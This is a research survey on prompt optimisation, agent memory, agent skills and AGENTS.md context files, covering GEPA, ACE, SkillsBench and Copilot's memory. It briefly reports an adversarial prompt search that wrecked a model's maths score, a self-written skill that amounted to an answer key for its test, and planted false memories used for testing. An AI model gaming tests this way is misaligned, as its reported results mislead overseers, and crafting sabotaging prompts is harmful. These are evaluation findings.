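GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average across six benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.9%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, reached 48.9%, although it used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points, and MIPROv2, an older method that chooses both instructions and examples, gained 5.6. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points.

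### ACE: a playbook of separate entries

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that methods like GEPA can drop useful detail. They use the term *brevity bias* for the tendency of automatic editing to drift toward short, generic prompts. In earlier work on generating software tests, repeated editing kept producing nearly the same instruction, essentially to write tests that check whether the code works.

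Their other concern is *context collapse*, a sudden loss of information when a model rewrites all of its accumulated notes at once. They saw it when they tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes after each task, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email and payments. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without any notes.

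Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, keeps a *playbook*, a list of separate entries that each hold one strategy, fact or common mistake, so that it doesn't have to rewrite the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or misled the model.

Three roles share the work, and the same model can fill all of them. The *Generator* attempts a task using the playbook and marks which entries helped or misled it. The *Reflector* reads the attempt and draws lessons from it, going over them up to five times. The *Curator* turns the lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, so the model can't shorten the existing entries. The code also removes near-duplicates by comparing the entries' vectors, and it can prune the playbook if it grows too long.

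Developers can build the playbook beforehand from training tasks, or let it grow during use. Testing a playbook as it grows is still fair, because the model answers each task before learning from it. The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.1 with extended reasoning switched off. In FiNER, the model sorts figures in financial filings into 139 categories, and in Formula it does financial calculations. "Labels" means the Reflector could see the correct answers.

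| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, built beforehand with labels | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, built beforehand with labels | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, built beforehand without labels | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, updated during the test with labels | not reported | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, updated during the test without labels | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

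ACE barely needed labels on AppWorld, because code that fails usually produces an error that the Reflector can learn from. FiNER provides no such signal. Without labels, a playbook built beforehand raised the FiNER score by only 0.4 points, and one that grew during the test lowered it by 3.4 points. A business that wants to use ACE on work like this would need people to supply correct answers for at least some of it.

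The gains were smaller with a stronger model. On AppWorld's normal tasks, a playbook built with labels raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average by 17 points and GPT-5.1's by 6.

Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage, in line with Anthropic's guide. Their disagreement with ACE comes mostly from having different tasks in mind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that answering questions from several documents often needs only brief, general instructions. But using dozens of app functions correctly depends on many small facts, and a summary will lose some of them.

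### Decay under repeated rewriting

Context collapse is easy to notice because the notes shrink by more than 99% in one step. Notes can also get worse gradually. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a benchmark of puzzles that return after a gap, cites the study by Zhang, Lin and colleagues as finding that when a model keeps rewriting its memory, the memory helps at first and then degrades.

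In one of the study's experiments, GPT-5.4 started with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without notes. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. Its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its notes after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once.

Choosing puzzles that the model had always solved exaggerates the fall from 100%, because some of those successes were luck. But luck can't explain the gap between the two ways of writing notes, because both were tested on the same puzzles. Accuracy also fell in a larger test. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

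Stronger models showed a similar pattern when they ran a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own notes:

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some drop from the best score is expected, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The comparison with no notes is more informative. Two models ended up scoring worse than they did without notes, one scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher.

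The model's notes went wrong when it merged lessons from puzzles with different rules. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice on moving an object misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. When the model saw only a narrow range of puzzles, its notes fitted those and failed on slight variations. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length alone did not cause the failures.

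### Do separate entries solve the problem?

Without ACE, the model completed 63.7% of AppWorld's normal tasks. With ACE, it completed 76.2% when ACE kept its playbook as separate entries, and 67.3% when Zhang, Hu and colleagues made ACE rewrite the whole playbook at each step. Most of ACE's gain on these tasks therefore came from keeping separate entries instead of rewriting the playbook.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on their puzzles by limiting what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

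| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

ACE wasn't one of these variants, but the one that adds and deletes notes is the most similar to it. That variant closed about three-fifths of the gap between rewriting notes and keeping the raw records. The rest of the gap remains because old notes influence new ones even when the model can't edit them, and because even when the model first writes a lesson, it leaves out some of what happened.

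The study also compared ACE itself, given labels, with putting all the raw records into the context. The raw records did better in six of seven combinations of model and benchmark. On ALFWorld with GPT-5-mini, for example, they scored 81% and ACE scored 56%. The exception was AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, where ACE won 76% to 73%. Raw records are therefore a strong baseline that any method of writing lessons should have to beat. A product used for years can't rely on them alone, though, because they keep growing and eventually won't fit in the context.

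Playbooks can outgrow the context window too. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 on long streams of mixed tasks. On one benchmark, the playbook passed 130,000 tokens, and the average score was 0.17, compared with 0.60 without the playbook. On another, it overflowed the model's 200,000-token limit, and the score was 0.05, compared with 0.64 without it. On a customer service benchmark, ACE did slightly better than no memory, 37.0% against 35.2%.

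These researchers were promoting a rival method, and their result may be due more to their settings than to ACE. In ACE's own tests on FiNER, pruning the playbook at anywhere from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens made almost no difference to accuracy. Still, their result shows that adding entries without a working limit can do as much damage as rewriting them.

### Testing each edit and keeping old versions

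All these methods need a way to reject bad edits. The obvious way is to test each edit on held-out tasks that the editing model never sees, and reject it if it lowers the score. GEPA does most of this. It keeps its starting prompt in the pool of candidates, so the prompt it returns can't have a lower average validation score than the starting prompt. ACE has no such step. Its counters record whether an entry seemed to help on the tasks where the model used it, but not how the entry affected other tasks.

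Reading prompt edits is a poor substitute for testing them. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. One prompt it found included a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. A person approving that prompt might have thought it odd, but would probably not have predicted the result.

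Testing takes many tokens, which is one reason to skip it. In a comparison on AppWorld, GEPA used 204 million input tokens, 139 million of them on validation, while ACE used 39 million in total. ACE could have tested its playbook on the same 57 validation tasks after every ten of its 90 training tasks. At the length of the finished playbook, each test would have taken about 21 million tokens and all nine would have taken 188 million, nearly five times ACE's actual total. Caching would lower the cost, since most of the playbook is the same from one task to the next, and testing edits in larger batches would lower it further by requiring fewer tests.

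A small held-out set can also miss small regressions. If an edit breaks 2% of all tasks, the chance that a random set of 57 contains none of them is 0.98⁵⁷, or about 32%. Forty edits that each lower the score by half a point would together lower it by 20 points, but a test that compares each version only with the previous one might miss the decline. It is safer to compare each version with the original too.

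A prompt that scores well on validation data can still do worse on a test. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following test from 36.9% to 28.2%, although it had chosen the prompt for its average validation score. Validation scores become less reliable the more often developers use them to choose between versions, so developers also need a final test set that they rarely touch, like the 20% of the data that the Medprompt team set aside.

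The other safeguard is to store every version of the text with its test scores, the tasks that prompted the change and the model in use at the time. Restoring the 18,282-token file from the step before would then have undone the collapse on AppWorld. Separate entries make smaller repairs possible. Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised an online shopping agent's success rate by deleting one entry that had led it to keep clicking through to the next page when it should have bought the product.

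Deleting a bad entry doesn't remove later entries that the model wrote under its influence. GEPA's record of which prompt came from which would help trace those later entries. If developers have kept the raw records, they can also discard the notes and write new ones from all the records at once. This procedure kept GPT-5.4 at 100% on its 19 puzzles.

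## Agent skills written by people and by models

Prompts and playbooks take up context on every request, but an agent opens a skill's folder only when a task needs it. It can therefore have hundreds of skills installed and read only a few. Anthropic published the format in October 2025, and other companies' coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, now use it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, though some appear in more than one collection.

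### What a skill contains

Every skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which begins with the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents, but about 60% of the public skills that Li and colleagues downloaded contain only SKILL.md.

An agent loads a skill in stages, unlike context files such as AGENTS.md. It starts with only the name and description of each installed skill in its context. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the full instructions, then opens scripts and other files as it needs them. The median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long, so a hundred files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 for a hundred 50-token descriptions.

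A skill with correct instructions is no use if its description doesn't lead the agent to load it. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent failed every trial with a skill for planning household chores for this reason. After the description alone was rewritten, the agent loaded the skill in all five trials and passed all five.

### One task with and without its skill

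In one SkillsBench task, an agent must use streamflow records from the US Geological Survey to identify which measuring stations are at risk of flooding. Agents without a skill improvised, for instance by choosing a simple threshold or fitting the wrong statistical distribution, and passed once in 54 attempts.

The skill for this task names the Survey's standard method, which fits a curve called the Log-Pearson Type III distribution to past floods. It also gives the Python functions to call and explains their parameters. With the skill installed, agents passed 37 of 54 attempts. The models' training data probably included this distribution, since it is standard in hydrology, but the models seem to have lacked the information that this task calls for it.

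### Three conditions in SkillsBench

The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and office work. Each task comes with a reference solution and a fixed test script that passes or fails the result, so no model judges the answers. Contributors took the *curated* skills from public collections or wrote them from their own experience. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software three times on each task, with and without these skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

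For three combinations, Li and colleagues added a third condition. An agent first wrote its own skills for the task using Anthropic's guide to skill writing. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent and model | No skill | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
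| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. A few trials with self-written skills are missing, but they could explain at most about three points of the drop.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which first appeared in February 2026, but older figures still circulate. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites an earlier version with 86 tasks in 11 fields, in which curated skills added about 16 points and self-written skills brought no average benefit. The tasks and models have since changed, and apparently so has the procedure for writing skills. In both versions, agents gained nothing on average from skills they wrote in one go, but it is less certain that such skills do harm.

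The gain from curated skills is probably larger than most users would see. Reviewers rejected tasks that skills didn't make noticeably easier, and the team chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on the team's 12-point scale, while public skills average 6.2. The team also didn't test whether adding the same amount of irrelevant text would have changed the scores.

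Gains were generally smaller on tasks with more instructions. Scores rose by 18 or 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, by 10 on tasks with four or more, and by only 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest documentation. Since these groups contain different tasks, the amount of instruction may not be the cause. Curated skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the instructions led the agent to follow an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked.

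### Why the self-written skills did badly

Li and colleagues examined some of the runs with self-written skills, choosing tasks where the conditions differed most. In ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. That explains why scores didn't rise, but not why they fell below the scores without any skill.

Claude Code sometimes put so much effort into writing the skill that too little was left for the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct 3D file while exploring the task but saved it only in a temporary folder, because its instructions were to write a skill and not to solve the task. The log ends with the agent still writing SKILL.md.

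Other skills contained mistakes that the next agent trusted. In one task, agents had to find the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill included a warning that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and a script to convert them. Two agents ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against that assumption. The team later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

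Even the clearest success for self-written skills came from a skill that would be of little use on another task. In a task about fixing a web page, the agent wrote a skill that listed the exact elements the test would check, which amounted to an answer key for that task.

### Knowledge or a calculator?

A curated skill can contain both written advice and working programs. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) tried to separate their effects on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio, checking its risks and analysing company accounts. Curated skills raised the mean score of eight models from 0.366 to 0.528, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Skills the models wrote themselves raised it to only 0.371.

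The gains were largest where the skills contained tested solvers. In portfolio construction, the mean score rose from 0.307 to 0.585. In the analysis of company accounts, it rose from 0.458 to 0.512, with no gain in extracting standard figures from filings, which was one part of that work.

Choosing a portfolio shows why a solver helps. For 30 stocks, the calculation needs a 900-entry table of how each stock's returns move with every other's. When a model copies those numbers into a tool call, some of the last digits change, which is enough to change the best portfolio. The scripts in the curated skills read the original data directly, so the model never has to copy it.

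Scores rose by 5.6 points on a 100-point scale when agents received only the documents, by 19.5 when they received only the tools, and by 16.2 when they received the full packages. The smaller gain from the full packages doesn't prove that the documents did harm, because the conditions differed slightly in what the agents could access. The agents without skills had no specialist finance tools, so much of the measured benefit of "skills" came from having those tools.

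The size of the gain also depends on the software around the model. With a different agent framework, Bek and colleagues measured a gain of 0.325, twice as large. They wrote the skills for their own benchmark, so both figures are probably too high for skills a firm might find elsewhere.

Agents in this study loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of episodes, so unopened files can't explain the poor result for those skills. These agents also used about twice as many tokens as agents with no skill. An agent has little chance to build and test a solver when it has 12 turns to write a procedure and complete the task.

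Good skills for each step may not produce a good final result. Bek and colleagues joined the finance tasks into a nine-stage process in which the agent worked from its own earlier outputs. Every stage passed its checks and the 33 portfolios were close to optimal, but none of them followed the client's restrictions.

### Testing and revising skills automatically

In both benchmarks, the skills the agent wrote went into use untested. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added testing in their system, SkillEvolver. It has four agents attempt a practice task with different strategies, then writes a skill based on what separated the successes from the failures. Fresh agents try the skill, and the system revises it based on where they went wrong. A separate agent checks each version for problems such as filenames copied from the practice task or a script that is never run.

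With Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 SkillsBench tasks, SkillEvolver scored 56.9%, compared with 43.6% for curated skills and 29.9% for no skill. It scored only 48.2% when it wrote the skill from the first attempts and didn't revise it. The full procedure cost about $4 per task.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published a more flexible version in October. An agent follows this loop:

1. It runs the current skill on practice tasks and reads the record to find out what failed.
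2. It writes one or two revised versions. For each, it predicts what will improve and states what result would show that the change had failed.
3. It scores the new versions and sends each to a separate reviewer, which sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning.
4. It chooses a version to keep and decides whether to continue, up to a limit of four new versions.

In one task, an agent has to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, plus a combined file for each group of parts. On the practice task, all 60 separate files were correct, but a combined file failed because the agent had put parts in the wrong groups and ignored each group's position in the scene. The optimising agent added rules on both points to the skill, along with a script that applies them. The original skill had failed every test trial, and the revised one passed all five.

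The loop's instructions are also a skill, so the same procedure can revise them. The original instructions were to prefer a new version that tied with the old one if it addressed a known failure. The revised instructions allowed this only if the record showed progress on that failure. After the change, the agent chose 54% of tied versions, down from 83%. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, the agent could not alter the scoring, and people still set the tasks, tests and budget.

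| Source of the skill | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Self-written in one go | 42.9% |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Skill∞, original instructions | 55.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, revised instructions | 60.7% |

All of these results come from GPT-6 Luna running in Codex, but Skill∞ also beat curated skills when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the agent software. *Evo-Harness* (2026), another system that writes skills from experience, raised scores on all five of its benchmarks.

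The comparison with people favours Skill∞. The practice tasks have the same structure as the test tasks but different data, and the optimising agent can read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. Contributors wrote the curated skills independently of the benchmark, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. A fairer comparison would let people revise their skills on the same practice tasks. Even with its advantage, Skill∞ did worse than curated skills in cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%), natural science and finance. The results still show that a model can write useful skills when it can test them.

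Practising on a different task can also teach the wrong rule. SkillEvolver prepared for filling in a California court form by practising on a medical intake form, where it learned to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. That was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" in that situation. Agents with the resulting skill failed all five attempts, while agents without a skill had passed all four. The second round of revision used the same medical form and strengthened the mistaken rule.

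To use either system, a firm needs an automatic test for the work, which many tasks don't have, and someone to read the results. Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing optimised skills before use, because they can include scripts that an agent may run without asking the user.

### When the collection grows

A new skill may help with its own task but disrupt others. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents a growing set of tools, skills or specialist agents that a lead agent could delegate work to. They started with the most commonly needed items and added rarer ones in three to six stages. The old tasks didn't change, and everything needed to solve them remained available. In the main test, the model's weights stayed fixed and the agent carried no memory from one stage to the next.

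*Backward transfer* measures how performance on earlier tasks changes after such additions. For one group of tasks, a simple relative version is

backward transfer = (later score − original score) / original score

Suppose an agent first solves 20 of 50 tasks, then solves 13 of the same 50 after the collection has grown. Its backward transfer is (13 − 20) / 20 = −35%, a change relative to the 20 tasks it first solved. Its pass rate across all 50 tasks falls by 14 percentage points, from 40% to 26%.

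The worst result Ke and colleagues report is −34.7%, after they added specialist agents. The worst results for tools and skills were −5.3% and −4.0%. The −34.7% comes from one of two test sets, where the system passed only about 4% of tasks with the growing collection, and a relative measure can swing widely when scores are that low. On the other test set, the system had a higher pass rate with the full collection of agents than with only the required ones (8.8% against 6.5%), though the difference was within the noise.

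The lead agent's choices on that second test set suggest how growth causes failures. When it failed a task it had previously solved, it had more often stopped calling specialists it had used successfully than given work to irrelevant newcomers.

On the larger test set, agents with the full tool catalogue passed 30.2% of tasks, compared with 26.0% for agents given only the tools each task required. The agents with the full catalogue used nearly three times as many tokens.

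A larger collection of skills made almost no difference to the overall pass rate, which was 18.9% on the larger test set either way. Loading skills in stages may have protected the agent from distraction, but the GPT-5 systems in these tests opened almost none of the skills on offer, which could also explain the result on its own. When Ke and colleagues offered only relevant skills, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 opened 82% of them. A model that uses skills this readily could benefit more from a large collection, but a bad or outdated skill in it could also do more harm.

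## What coding agents are told about a project: AGENTS.md files and Copilot's memories

Unlike skills, context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are loaded in every session. Developers usually keep them in the top folder of the *repository*, which holds a project's code and its history. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also writes its own short notes about a repository and checks them against the code before using them.

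Storing a fact in an AGENTS.md file or Copilot's memories saves little work if the agent can find that fact in one or two search steps. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* (2026) and found that none of them searches code with embeddings. The agents search for exact text and file names, then open what they find.

### What developers write

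Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories for *Agent READMEs* (2025). The median length ranged from 336 words for AGENTS.md to 535 for Copilot's equivalent file. In a sample of 332 files, 76% explained how to test the code, 71% gave coding details such as style rules, and 68% described the architecture. Only 15% covered security, and about as many covered performance.

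*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census from October 2026, gives a higher median, 818 words. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the census measures a project's whole set of instructions.

Developers had edited about 60% to 67% of the files more than once, depending on the agent, typically one to three days apart. They mostly added text. The median edit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for all three kinds of file. Of the 100 edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 66 added instructions and 32 revised existing ones. One revision changed `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup` so that the command would run the project's own setup script.

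### Success rates and cost

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents finish real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from popular Python projects that have no context files. They also built CTXBench from 138 tasks in 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. For each task, an agent receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, and tests it hasn't seen check whether its solution works.

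Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file that it had generated using its maker's recommended command. On CTXBench, it also attempted the task with the developers' own file. The results for CTXBench were:

| Model (agent) | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
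| GPT-5.1 mini (Codex) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder (Qwen Code) | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 1.8. Neither change was statistically significant. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average success rate by half a point.

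These results don't rule out a modest benefit. The p-value of 0.21 for the developers' files implies that the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about four points, with a p-value of 0.038, but this is weak evidence because that p-value is the smallest of four.

The rise in cost is clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench fell by 21% and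 its success rate barely changed.

Tool names are easy to count, and agents may follow other instructions less reliably. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined instructions one by one and found that compliance clusters around two very different levels, so the average is a poor guide to how well agents follow any particular instruction.

Most of the generated files, and eight of the 12 files written by developers, included an overview of the codebase. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing with a context file as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with one, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, although the text was already in its context.

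### Loading the file always, sometimes or never

AGENTS.md files might work better if agents read only the parts they needed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three arrangements on tasks from three Python repositories. The agent had the whole AGENTS.md in its context throughout, could open pages on particular topics on demand, or had neither. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three runs per arrangement.

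| Agent | No context | Always loaded | Opened on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment was too small to settle the question. Khatri estimates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. In two of the repositories, the on-demand pages also contained different information from AGENTS.md. They were automatically generated wikis, about 10 and 18 times as long.

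Khatri also examined the failures. In one task, the agent's code should have refreshed a login token before it expired, but instead it retried after a request had failed. In another, the agent had the right rule to enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Nothing in the project's AGENTS.md would have prevented these programming mistakes.

### Why some studies find savings

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which Lulla and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 124 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Lulla and colleagues reported that AGENTS.md made the agent more efficient, with a shorter median running time and fewer output tokens.

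This is compatible with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Dollar cost includes input tokens, which a context file adds to at every step, while a count of output tokens excludes them. A few very long runs can also raise an average cost while hardly affecting a median.

The file's content matters too. One of Khatri's repositories, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt, and attempts took 45 minutes on average. With the file always loaded, those averages fell to 2.4 runs and 34 minutes. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, but it makes sense that the warning would save time by discouraging full test runs. Instructions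 to test more would have the opposite effect.

Khatri also suggests that the earlier studies disagree because one used Codex and the other used Claude. That can't be the explanation, since two of the four agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested ran in Codex.

### When the file contains something new

A simple explanation for the small effect on success is that most context files repeat what an agent can quickly find for itself. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating context files as before, then deleting all other documentation from the repositories. The generated files now raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files, whereas they had not helped when the agent could read the original documentation. The test showed only a small gain and did not include Claude Code, but it is the most direct evidence for the explanation.

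In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from one version of a library to the next. Each task had 12 requirements. Without the rules or the source files, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 attempts. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine in 299 of 300 attempts. The contrast is unsurprising because nobody could guess invented rules, but it shows that models can use facts they lack when the prompt supplies them.

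Many useful facts are in the code but take a long time to find. In *Stratum* (2026), Sehgal and Panahandeh gave a new agent the notes from another agent's earlier session. The new agent identified the file responsible for a bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent that could only search. The experiment covered only eight bugs.

The explanation therefore seems right about success, although supplying a missing fact won't help an agent that fails for some other reason. It is less accurate about effort. In one of the experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 5.8 tool calls to fix a bug when the file gave the right test command, and 7.8 when it gave none and the agent had to work out the command for itself.

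These benchmarks also don't measure some of the benefits people want from context files. Tests check whether the code works, so code that ignores the team's naming rules or puts a new module in the wrong folder will usually pass. A file that prevents those mistakes could save reviewers a lot of work without raising the success rate.

### Outdated lines

Developers add more to context files than they delete, so old instructions tend to stay. A study that Mehtiyev and colleagues cite found that in 23% of 356 repositories, these files contained possibly outdated references to code.

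Mehtiyev and colleagues tested the effect of such lines using three from real projects. One was in the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, and gave a command for running a group of tests that the developers had since moved to another folder. The team planted small bugs in the projects' code, then had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to fix them with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed.

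With the old test command in place, agents tried to use the missing folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests and failed, but the agents had usually passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

The agents eventually noticed the outdated command and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark that records only success would not show the problem. Sonnet typically used two more tool calls with the outdated command than with the correct one. Deleting the command didn't help, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting an outdated line is therefore better than removing it, at least when the agent needs the information.

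An outdated file location in another project had no effect in 84 runs because none of the tasks required that file. No agent corrected the context file in any of the study's 732 runs. The tasks didn't ask for corrections, but without them the next agent will read the same mistake.

An outdated coding convention can do more damage, because the agent may follow it without getting an error. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a choice between two ways to write a piece of code. The agents chose the better way every time when they had a written standard that matched the code, a third of the time when they had no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse way.

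Adding a sentence to the instructions can expose such conflicts. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) added one that told agents to follow the existing code and report any inconsistency with the documentation. Both agents they tested reported the conflicts in all 160 runs, but someone still has to read the reports and correct the file.

### How Copilot stores and checks a memory

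Checking is a routine part of Copilot's repository memory, whose design GitHub (2026) explained in a January engineering post. When an agent finds something that may matter in later work, it can store a memory with a subject, a fact, citations to specific lines of code and a reason for keeping it.

In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a pull request that changes the same version number in three files. It records that the numbers must match, cites the line in each file, and adds that a mismatch can cause bugs. If a developer later changes only one of them, Copilot can point out the other two.

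The memory then goes through these steps:

1. When a new session starts, the software puts the repository's most recent memories in the agent's context.
2. Before using a memory, the agent opens the cited lines in the version of the code it is working on.
3. If those lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version.
4. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date.
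5. The software deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's documentation.

This procedure would probably have caught pyflow's outdated test command, since the folder named in the command no longer exists. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up memories in the background, but decided it would be complex and expensive and would still leave some conflicts to resolve when an agent used a memory.

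Checking the cited lines can miss a memory that has become incomplete. If a developer adds the version number to a fourth file, the original three lines still match and the memory passes. Some knowledge has no line to cite, such as the reason a team stopped using a library. The expiry rule can also remove a correct note about a task that comes up only every few months. Permanent rules and rare procedures are therefore safer in AGENTS.md.

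The check also depends on the model following its prompt. GitHub promises in its documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts, but the January post describes an instruction to the agent and no software that blocks unchecked memories. *EA-Graph* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which software links each claim to the content that supported it and withdraws the claim if that content changes. This would stop an agent from skipping the check, but it could discard correct facts after harmless edits.

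GitHub tested the check by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but does not say how many trials it ran. A false memory citing code that appears to support it would be a harder test.

Copilot creates repository memories only when someone with permission to change the code is using it. Repository owners can read and delete these memories, but nobody has to approve them first. A team can review each edit to AGENTS.md as it would any other change to the code. Copilot's memory has been on by default for individual paid plans since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In May, GitHub let administrators turn it off for a repository, but doing so doesn't delete the facts already stored (*Copilot Memory has more controls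 for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026).

Copilot can now also remember a user's personal preferences. It can't check these against code, so it judges for itself whether a preference still applies. In June 2026, GitHub's documentation still described the whole memory feature as a preview.

### GitHub's A/B tests

GitHub measured the effect of memory on its users with A/B tests, which randomly assign work to a version with or without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For Copilot's code reviews, 77% of the feedback on comments was positive with memory and 75% without it. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences.

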